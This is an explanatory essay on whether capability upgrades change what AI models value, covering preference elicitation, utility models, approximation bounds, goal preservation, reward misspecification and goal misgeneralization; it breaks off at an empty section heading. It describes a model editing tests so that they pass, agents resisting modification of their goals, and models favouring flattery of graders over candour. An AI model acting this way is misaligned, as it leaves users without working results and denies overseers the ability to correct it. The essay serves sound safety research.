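# Do capability upgrades change what an AI model values?

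## What it means for a model to value something, and what counts as an upgrade

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google turn these models into assistants, and every few months they replace them with versions that are more capable, or about as capable and cheaper to run. When an old version and its replacement are given the same choice between two outcomes, they often pick differently. AI safety researchers want to know whether this means the new model values different things. The answer matters because developers test a model's behavior before releasing it and hope the findings will still apply to the next one, and because models now work for hours with nobody checking each decision.

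In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of several Claude models' task preferences in the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic assembled 3,600 tasks, most of them based on what people ask Claude to do. It showed each model two tasks at a time and asked the model to carry out the one it preferred. After 50 rounds, Anthropic used each model's choices to rate every task, much as chess federations rate players. It also had a language model score the tasks on difficulty, harmfulness, agency (how much freedom the task allows) and a few other qualities. Mythos Preview's ratings tracked difficulty more closely than those of any earlier model in the test. It was also the only model whose ratings rose with agency to a statistically significant degree. In one pairing, Mythos Preview chose to develop an art experience about an animal's sensory world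 instead of a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter was more useful.

The newer model may have a stronger preference for difficult tasks. Or all these models may prefer difficult tasks equally, and the older ones' choices may have looked more random because they were worse at telling which tasks were difficult. The preference might also be for something other than difficulty, since the difficult tasks in this set tended to be novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a cleaner test that varies one quality of a task and holds the others constant. This helps separate difficulty from novelty, but distinguishing a stronger preference from a more consistent one requires a definition of value and some arithmetic.

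### Effective values

A model's *effective values* are the ranking of outcomes that best explains its choices, regardless of what happens inside it. A simple mechanism and a creature with feelings would have the same effective values if they made the same choices. This definition is narrower than what a model "really" wants, and it avoids an argument about machine minds that nobody is close to settling.

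Economists have inferred people's preferences from their choices since Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference in 1938, and researchers who study models have borrowed the idea. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues examined 308,210 conversations with Claude and counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence a response, judging from the responses alone. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

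Some ranking will always best explain a model's choices, even if the model answers at random. So researchers fit the ranking to part of the choices and check how well it predicts the rest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models, using outcomes that concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. Their rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average. Tim, a researcher who posted interim results on the Alignment Forum, ranked about 3,300 broader values, such as "legal justice" and "copyright respect", from models' answers to chat questions that set two values against each other. His rankings were less accurate, predicting 88.1% of the held-back comparisons for xAI's Grok-4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would score 50%.

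Some of that gap probably comes from the material, because a one-letter answer about two plain outcomes is easier to predict than a paragraph that a grader has scored for two vague virtues. Still, on this evidence o4-mini hardly had a ranking of those values, so it would make little sense to ask whether an upgrade had changed it.

### Turning choices into numbers

The standard procedure comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also found that larger models' choices fit a single ranking better. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, among them "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They show the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and it must choose one by answering with its letter. Because its answers vary, they usually ask each question ten times. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so they start with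 a sample, fit a provisional ranking, and then choose more pairs of outcomes that seem close in that ranking and that they have seldom compared.

Mazeika and colleagues show the model each pair of options in both orders. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both when it fell to $1,000. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A when it has no third answer. Averaging over the two orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and the averaged choices fit a ranking markedly better. But a meaningless habit of favouring the first option would produce the same pattern, since it too would decide only the close calls, and removing it would also improve the fit. Wang and colleagues instead randomise the positions and estimate the bias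 separately. They found it was large for several models.

The last step is to fit a *utility model*, a set of numbers, one per outcome, that predicts which of two outcomes the model will pick. Mazeika and colleagues use a form that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and on any one occasion its utility scatters around that average in a bell curve with spread σ(x). The model picks whichever outcome happens to come out higher. If the two scatter independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chance that the model picks x over y is therefore

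P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the μ's and σ's that best match the observed choices, and the order of the μ's is the ranking.

Suppose a model values a kayak at 1.0 on average and a pet parrot at 0.8, each with a σ of 0.5. The gap of 0.2, divided by √0.5 (about 0.71), is 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is about 0.61, so the model chooses the kayak about 61% of the time. If an upgrade cuts each σ to 0.1 without changing the averages, the same gap divided by √0.02 is 1.41, and the model chooses the kayak about 92% of the time. Someone who only counted choices would report a large shift towards kayaks, even though the ranking is unchanged.

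The Bradley-Terry model, a common alternative, gives each item a single strength and no separate spread. The difference between two strengths is the log-odds that one item beats the other. Chess ratings work this way, and Wang and colleagues convert their strengths to the chess scale, on which a lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of the time. Tim points out that Bradley-Terry assumes transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and strengths that stay the same in every context. Thurstone's model, in the form above, has much the same limits. If an AI model ranks candour above tact in a code review but below it in a eulogy, a single number for each value won't describe its preferences in either setting.

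### Less noise or stronger preference

The kayak's 92% win rate could also come from a change in the averages. If each σ stays at 0.5 and the averages move to 5.0 and 4.0, the gap is 1.0, dividing by 0.71 gives 1.41 again, and the kayak still wins 92% of the time. In general, multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number changes no prediction, because the number cancels out of the fraction, so the scale of such a fit is arbitrary. More choices between outcomes therefore can't distinguish a model that has become uniformly less noisy from one whose preferences have all grown stronger by the same factor.

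Bradley-Terry fits have the same ambiguity. They have no separate parameter for noise, so a model that chooses more consistently shows wider gaps between its items. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a random utility account that treats a single output token (one piece of text) as the choice, and it also recovers utility differences only up to a scale factor. Wang and colleagues report that preference strength, the average distance of predicted choices from 50–50, rises with capability. That finding fits equally well with more capable models caring more or choosing more consistently.

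Anyone can produce the effect on purpose by changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. For a single question with two possible answers, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so a 61% preference becomes 71%. It would be odd to say that this change gives the model new values. Mazeika and colleagues tried several temperatures on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the average utilities from the different settings correlated at above 0.99.

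Positive rescaling can't reverse a ranking. If the parrot beats the kayak more than half the time after an upgrade, its μ must now be the higher one. Rescaling also can't change an exchange rate, which is how much of one good a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues estimate exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of N units of each good. If two goods both have an a of 1, and b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second, then one unit of the first is worth about ten of the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Multiplying both curves by five leaves that rate unchanged. If the rate falls to three after an upgrade, the model's trade-offs have changed, though either a new taste or a better understanding of what the goods involve could be the cause.

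Random choices weaken a correlation, so Claude Mythos Preview's choices could correlate more strongly with difficulty than older models' choices did just because they are less noisy. The correlation with agency is harder to explain this way, unless the older models had a weak one that was hidden by noise.

### Stated and revealed preference

A model's *stated* preference is what it says it prefers. Its *revealed* preference is what it picks when it must then act on the choice. The kayak questions elicit stated preferences, since nobody hands over a kayak. Wang and colleagues made 20 models do what they had chosen: sort the longer or the shorter list of words, answer one of two questions, start on one of two professional assignments. (They cut the assignments off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models could not know that when choosing.)

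The two kinds of preference can differ within one model, so a ranking that accurately predicts its one-letter answers may be a poor guide to its conduct. Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic, found that the model gave largely consistent reports of which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks those reports only weakly predicted its choices. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman, whose fitted rankings predicted stated choices so well, found no reliable effect when they used the preferred outcomes as incentives for better work.

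*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses "revealed" more loosely, applying it to choices between two actions in a written moral dilemma, though the model carries out neither. In one version of the test, the model may also answer "Equal" or "Depends". The ranking leaves those answers out, so a model that often declines to choose an action can still get a neat ranking.

Wording can change a stated preference as much as an upgrade might. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose between an improvement to its own circumstances and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Asked plainly, the model chose the improvement 47% of the time. It did so 80% of the time when the question began with a statement that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The models Anthropic compared stayed in the same order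 under every wording. A comparison between two versions can be sound if both get the same question, even where the percentages mean little on their own.

### The kinds of upgrade

A *capability upgrade* is any change meant to make a model more capable, or cheaper to run at similar capability. These changes occur at different stages of a model's development and use.

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The developer gives the model example answers to imitate, trains it on comparisons between pairs of answers, or uses *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task,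 a grader (a person or an automatic process) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The *target* of training is what it pushes a model towards, and the target the developer intends can differ from the one the training signal defines. Anthropic aimed the post-training of Claude Mythos 5.1 at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but training adjusts the weights using examples and scores. Developers also save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training, so researchers can compare a model with its earlier versions.

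| Upgrade | Weights | Training signal | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | New, and usually more of them | Still text prediction, with more data or more computation | Rises with the size of the model |
| Further post-training | Adjusted | New examples, comparisons or graders | Similar, unless the model learns to write at greater length |
| Distillation | A separate, usually smaller set for the "student" model | The outputs or probabilities of a "teacher" model | Falls if the student is smaller |
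| Quantization | The same weights, rounded to fewer bits | Usually none | Similar, with less memory |
| More sampling | Unchanged | None | Several answers and a choice among them |
| Longer reasoning | Unchanged | None | More working before the answer |

The last two rows come closest to a clean experiment because the model itself stays fixed. Users of Claude Opus 4.8 can set an effort level, and Anthropic says that at higher levels the model thinks more often and more deeply before it responds. Sampling can make a preference much more pronounced. If you ask the model with the 61% preference for kayaks 101 times and take the majority answer, the kayak wins about 99% of the time. If a separate program picks the best answer instead, that program's preferences also affect the result. A new release is much harder to interpret because it may combine a bigger pretraining run, different graders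 and longer reasoning, any of which could explain a changed choice.

Quantization counts as an upgrade only because it makes a model cheaper to run. It stores the model's weights less precisely, so they take up less memory. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8. A quantized copy has the same training as the original and loses only some fine detail in the weights, so it makes a good test of whether a near-copy keeps the same values. Researchers sometimes assume that it does. For example, Mazeika and colleagues used an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B in their comparison of large and small models.

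There are three competing views of these changes. The first is that training aims successive models at much the same target, and better models get closer to it. Mythos Preview may therefore have picked harder tasks because it was better at recognising the substantial work that its predecessors also favoured. The second is that the effective objective changes as capability grows, and the preference for difficulty and freedom is new. The third, sceptical view is that models have no fixed values to keep or lose, and that Mythos Preview might have chosen the water filter if it had been asked a different question.

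## The case that a better model keeps the same values

A few lines of algebra support the first view, that better models get closer to a fixed target.

### The approximation bound

Let Q(x) be the worth of option x according to the target, and let Q̂(x) be a model's estimate of it. Suppose no estimate is off by more than ε. The model takes the option with the highest estimate, b, when the best option was really a. Then

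Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − ε ≥ Q̂(a) − ε ≥ Q(a) − 2ε

The first step holds because the estimate for b is at most ε too high, the second because the estimate for b is at least as high as the estimate for a, and the third because the estimate for a is at most ε too low. So the model's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one, and halving ε halves that limit.

Say a user's program keeps crashing. According to the target, repairing the bug is worth 10, explaining it to the user 8.5, and hiding the error message 4. A model whose estimates can be off by 1 might rate repairing at 9.2 and explaining at 9.4. It would explain, and lose 1.5. It would never hide the message, which it can rate no higher than 5. A better model, off by at most 0.5, rates repairing at 9.5 or more and explaining at 9.0 or less, so it always repairs. Anyone comparing the two would see a taste for explaining turn into a taste for repairing,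 although both models were aiming at the same ranking. (A language model may compute nothing like Q̂. The argument only needs it to choose as if it did, and the averages in a utility model can stand in for the estimates once they are on the target's scale.)

Most real work is a series of decisions, and errors could pile up. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, brought to machine learning a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas: small errors in estimated value can't lead to arbitrarily bad performance. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) gives the common form. An agent estimates the long-run value of every situation to within ε, looks one step ahead, and moves towards the best. Rewards shrink by a factor γ, somewhat below 1, for each step of delay. Since the estimates concern the next step, one choice costs at most 2γε. The agent may err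 again at every later step, so the total is at most

2γε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)

The bound on the loss is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99, which suits tasks of around a hundred steps. A guarantee that is adequate for a single answer is therefore weak for a day's work. The true loss is probably smaller, because the bound assumes the worst at each step. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for agents that weigh risk as well as average outcomes.

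All of this is proved. The dispute is over whether the target stays the same from one model to the next and whether ε shrinks as models become more capable.

### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that a model's good aims are likely to carry over to new situations better than its skills. Many alignment researchers expect the opposite. *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "capabilities generalizes better than alignment", meaning that a model's skills would carry over but its good aims wouldn't. Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper on training with human feedback. That method uses a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, to train the model that writes the answers. The remark was a conjecture that the reward model usually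 generalises better than the model it trains.

Millidge thinks we should expect this. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. If such a small addition is enough, the large model must already represent most of what people care about. He thinks it learns this in pretraining with almost no extra effort, because people constantly write about their values. On this account, a model that understands the world better will also have better concepts of harm and fairness, so ε falls as a by-product of capability.

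He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. A judge can also be cautious in a way that an agent can't. If it can't tell how good an outcome would be, it can assume the outcome is bad, and that usually causes no problems.

The reward-model evidence does show that a capable model can recognise what people value, but not that it will act on that knowledge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle was never that models misunderstand what their supervisors want. Training favours simple solutions, and the essay claims that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting on human values. A model that understands people's moral judgements very well could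 use that understanding to do good or to impress whoever is scoring its answers.

Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how an agent comes to be motivated by a value, and he leaves open which values developers should choose. In 2024, he also cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting is harder than judging. Models now work unsupervised for hours, so that gap has narrowed.

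### Evolution as a poor guide

Human history is a large part of why people fear that an AI's aims will lag behind its abilities. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but it produced people who want many other things, and whose abilities then grew enormously within a few thousand years. If training resembles evolution, an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever aims training had given it, which alignment researchers call the sharp left turn.

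Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training differs from human evolution in the respect that matters. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life and loses nearly all of that learning at death. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, at two per second, for every update to the genome. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Human abilities grew so quickly because so much learning had previously been lost. AI training doesn't lose learning in this way, because developers put most of their computation into one large training run that adjusts the network's weights directly.

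Pope makes a similar point about values. People alive today never lived in the ancestral environment, so they are not an example of people who were trained in one environment and whose aims went astray in another. Pope describes ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data. We can therefore learn little from their different aims about what one trained network will do when it meets something new.

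He then lists eight AI alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as a better balance between model size and training data. Across the 88 possible pairs, he expects no advance to wreck a technique, though some techniques would need retuning. For instance, if a network looked up documents while it wrote, developers would probably need to find new settings for training it on human feedback. He suggests that researchers test his prediction by picking pairs at random and measuring how much the advance damages the technique.

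This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it only removes a reason to expect change and doesn't show that values stay the same. Most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable without changing the training signal. Pope thinks a model gets its values mainly from its data and hardly at all from its architecture. He considers it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data, because feedback loops could move them away from human values. By his reasoning, rounding a model's weights should affect its values much less than new training examples and new graders, and new releases are usually trained with both.

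### Correcting the remaining errors

Some writers think a model could start with sizeable errors in its values and still end up with the right ones. A *value learner* is an AI that revises its picture of what people want as evidence comes in. If that picture starts close enough to the truth, it should converge on the truth. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that this holds for any sufficiently capable AI whose goals are nearly right, even if nobody designed it as a value learner.

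The essay sets out the reasoning such an AI would follow. The AI makes mistakes because its knowledge and computing power are limited, and the people who built it made mistakes too. A made object has the purpose its makers intended, or would have intended if they had made no errors. Any mismatch between the AI's goals and human values is therefore a defect, and the way to repair it is to study what people value.

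For this to work, the AI has to be willing to revise its goals. It can't use its present goals to decide whether to revise them, because by that standard it would always decide against it. It also has to care what people want, and its revisions have to make progress on balance, which the essay compares to a large and difficult research project.

Whether repeated revision corrects an AI's values can depend on how wrong they are at the start. In a toy example, each round of revision squares the error, which is scaled so that 1 is the threshold between shrinking and growing. An error of 0.9 shrinks to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. An error of 1.1 grows to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59, because the AI uses slightly wrong values to decide what counts as an improvement, and the mistakes compound. Nobody has measured where this threshold lies for a real model.

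The step about purpose is the most open to doubt. An AI could accept that its makers intended something else and still not be motivated to comply, so the essay has to assume that it already cares. The essay also warns that a language model learned to act from human writing, so by default it will reason like a person with interests of its own and may never see itself as a tool with a maker's purpose.

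### Protecting present goals

An older argument supports stable values for nearly the opposite reason. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its goals from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against everything it now cares about. The agent refuses the change because it would be disastrous for its present goal.

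Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own goals. It might delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and the agent never expects to use it. Or it might gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting its rivals know, since a credible threat deters attacks.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and proves that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Its example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome a perfect score of 1. Suppose that, under its original goal, the program earns 0.6 per step by playing properly and 0.1 once it stops trying. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a constant score per step has a total value of ten times that score, so continuing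 to play properly is worth 6.

| How the agent rates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 6 | 10 | It makes the swap |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing how the swap changes its play ("ignorant") | 6 | 6 | It may swap by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change ("realistic") | 6 | 1 | It refuses |

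Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that the realistic kind of agent has at least one optimal way of acting that leaves its goal unchanged. Everitt and colleagues later proved the stronger result that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself under every optimal way of acting.

The theorems concern agents that maximise expected utility. Omohundro expects capable AIs to be like this because anything else wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. As Bales lays out the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to trades that are certain to lose them something they value, and sophisticated systems will probably avoid this vulnerability. Current models may be far from this ideal. Tim's ranking of o4-mini's values predicted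 its choices only a little better than guessing.

Developers carry out upgrades and don't need the model's agreement, so a model that wanted to keep its goals would go through the next round of training anyway. The argument therefore matters mainly where a model can influence its own training or helps to build its successor. Such a model would also protect mistakes in its goals. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents, which will resist if their designers specified the goal wrongly and try to fix it.

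Goal preservation is in tension with self-correction. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning about human values changes the agent's utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. Goal preservation and self-correction are compatible only if the agent has a fixed goal from the start, something like "whatever people really value", and learning makes its beliefs about what that is more accurate.

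### Asking models about being modified

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* looked for signs that today's models would protect good values. It asked 22 models available in late 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, how much they would want to be modified to have more or less of 173 traits, such as honesty or slowness. The models answered on a five-point scale. The author scored each trait for its relevance to alignment and to capability, took ratings of how pleasant the words sound from a published list, and correlated the scores with the models' answers.

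Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking, but their other preferences differed by developer. The correlation between a trait's alignment score and a model's preference for it ranged from about 0.62 to 0.72 for Anthropic's models and was 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1, too small to distinguish from zero. How pleasant the traits' wording sounded explained a good part of these correlations. With that effect removed, the correlations fell by 31% to 77% but stayed positive for models from companies other than xAI, and turned negative for all the Grok models.

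The author concludes that developers aim at alignment and that models wouldn't drift towards it by themselves. But the data would look the same if models had a weak pull towards alignment that xAI's training overcame. In either case, the results fit the view that each developer sets a target and its models track it. They don't fit as well with the idea that more capable models track it more closely. Anthropic's correlation rose from 0.615 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.723 for Opus 4.5 (some of that rise could come from less random answering). But OpenAI's small GPT-5-Mini scored 0.733, and its flagship GPT-5.1 scored only 0.579.

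These are stated preferences about hypothetical changes. GPT-4o's answers were strongly against becoming more manipulative and somewhat against becoming more sycophantic, yet it was the model people criticised most for flattering its users. The simplest explanation is that training produced the approved answer and the flattering manner separately. The alignment scores also reflect the judgement of one person, who counted a wish for autonomy as misaligned. Most models' answers favoured becoming more helpful but were lukewarm or hostile about becoming more "controllable" or "obedient".

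### Small on average, or small everywhere

The approximation bound uses the largest error over all options. Training reduces the average error over the training data, which can be small even when the error on one option is large. For example, a model might choose among 1,000 options, the best of which is worth 10. If it estimates 999 of them perfectly but rates the last one, which is worthless, at 11, its average error is 0.011, but it picks the worthless option and loses 10. *Approximate Dynamic Programming based on Projection onto the (min,+) subsemimodule* (2014) makes the same point about a family of planning methods, whose guarantees cover a kind of average error and so don't establish how bad the resulting choices can be.

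Greater capability can make this worse, because a more capable model thinks of more options. If one option in 10,000 is badly overrated, a model that considers ten at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A model that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance, and it will choose the bad option if it finds it, because it picks whatever it rates highest. The model would stay as safe as before only if these errors became rarer as fast as its search widened. Millidge admits that a reward model can have such flaws, which a stronger model could find by optimising against it without restraint. His advice to assume the worst about unfamiliar outcomes would help, as long as the model can tell which ones are unfamiliar.

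OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some idea of how quickly good behaviour can fade as a model moves further from its training data. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI gave a model documents meant to make it either aligned or misaligned. The two versions behaved differently on tests close to those documents, but the difference largely disappeared on more realistic chat and agent tests. Bad behaviour faded too, so the misaligned documents did no lasting harm. OpenAI presents this as an early negative result for one technique, but it does mean that a low error near the training data is poor evidence of a low error elsewhere.

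### A fixed target that is the wrong one

Even a perfect approximation of the training target helps only if the target is the one the developers intended. Suppose the developers value candid code reviews at 8 and flattering ones at 3, but train the model on the approval of raters, who give candour 6 and flattery 7. A model whose estimates of approval are off by up to 1 will sometimes rate candour higher and give an honest review. A model whose estimates are off by at most 0.1 will always flatter. Both models have the same target, and the better one approximates it more closely, but anyone who infers values from choices will see a shift from candour to flattery. This is a practical worry because several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue what the grader rewards.

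### What would count against the view

The bound implies that upgrades should mostly reverse preferences that were weak to begin with, which researchers can test. Suppose an old model, with errors of at most ε₁, rates x above y by a gap g. By the target's standard, x must then lead by at least g − 2ε₁, and a new model with errors of at most ε₂ must rate x higher by at least g − 2ε₁ − 2ε₂. If ε₁ is 1 and ε₂ is 0.5, the new model must still prefer x whenever g is above 3. If upgrades often reversed the old model's strong preferences, one of the models would have to be badly wrong about the target, or the target would have to have changed.

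If successive models are converging on one answer, the changes in their exchange rates should also eventually shrink. A rate that keeps moving in the same direction with every generation would be hard to explain as a shrinking error.

For either test to mean much, supporters of the view would need to name the target beforehand, because otherwise they could describe any change as progress towards it. They could do this by, for example, listing the choices that Claude's constitution favours in situations unlike the training data. If more capable models made those choices less often, that would be evidence against the view.

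## The case that values move as capability grows

People who expect a model's values to change as it becomes more capable have at least four processes in mind. A stronger model may gain new options, meet situations that its training left ambiguous, learn concepts that its old goals don't fit, or reflect on its values and simplify them. Arguments about AI risk often treat these processes as one, but they require different evidence, and some of them don't change the model's values at all.

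### New options

Suppose developers want a coding model to repair broken programs, and as a proxy they train it on how many of ten tests the program passes. The model can repair the program, or it can edit the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. Editing the tests takes skill, because a clumsy edit breaks the test file and makes every test fail. The table gives average results for three models. It treats a repair's value to the user as equal to its test score, and an edited test file as worth nothing.

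| Model | Tests passed by repairing | Tests passed by editing the tests | What it does | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7 | 1 | Repairs | 7 |
| Medium | 8.5 | 8 | Repairs | 8.5 |
| Strong | 9 | 9.9 | Edits | 0 |

The user gets a better service from the medium model than from the weak one, and then nothing at all from the strong one. It would be natural to say that the strong model has stopped caring about working code. But all three models follow the same rule, which is to do whatever passes more tests, and only their abilities differ. (Sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores highest can extend a model's reach in a similar way.)

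Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops like this in small simulations. They built nine proxy rewards across four environments: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the network, and also measured the reward they wanted. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous highway cars never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the cars on the ramp were stuck.

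As capability grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them once the network passed a certain size. More capability did no such harm in the other four cases. For example, one Atari proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points. These were small agents trained only in simulation, and the researchers picked the proxies, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere. The more useful finding is that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases, including some that went wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a proxy that tracks the intended goal in the current model will still track it in the next one.

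Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version. Their agent knows its environment thoroughly and chooses whatever scores best on a fixed proxy that judges only outcomes. They compare it with two others. One acts in complete ignorance, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other pursues an arbitrary goal with great competence, which tends to be disastrous. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between the two. For the agent's expected result to reach V, the proxy must carry at least

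(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome (the highest such chance, if outcomes differ), and v is roughly what competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is worth to the designer. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are.

If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a trillion, the proxy needs 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes, of information about the designer's preferences. With p at one in a million, it needs 4 million bits, or four million yes-or-no judgements, which a large company could collect. The requirement therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny, because they define an "outcome" as the whole future history of what the agent observes. The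 theorem also assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption for groups of similar outcomes, but anyone persuaded by Millidge's argument that models learn human values from text would expect much broader generalisation.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. There is a proxy that beats the harmless baseline, however few bits the designer can supply, as long as the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it. The medium model in the table is an example.

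### Ambiguous training

The strong coding model pursued exactly what its training signal rewarded. Often, though, several goals would earn full reward in training, and the signal doesn't determine which one a model learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when such an agent meets something new. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

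Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still got to the end of the level competently. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same score in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

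In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful for opening chests. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, treating keys as a goal in themselves even though the extra ones were useless.

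Fairly small changes to the training data helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level during training, which was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

The agent probably never had the goal of getting the coin, so moving the coin probably didn't change its goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage could easily come from being better at staying alive. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They had hoped that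 an agent could notice an unfamiliar situation and ask a supervisor for help. With the methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes, which makes sense if that state didn't register that the coin had moved.

A language model has concepts such as honesty and working code, which should make the intended goal easier to learn. But the same training data may also fit the goal of pleasing whoever grades its answers.

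Capability matters in two ways. First, a weak agent falls into a pit halfway along the level before anyone can tell where it is heading, while a stronger one reaches the wall. Second, the goal that is easiest to learn from the same data may be different for a larger network. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour each time they repeated training from a new random start, so chance alone didn't change the goal in their games, but they always used the same kind of network.

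### New concepts

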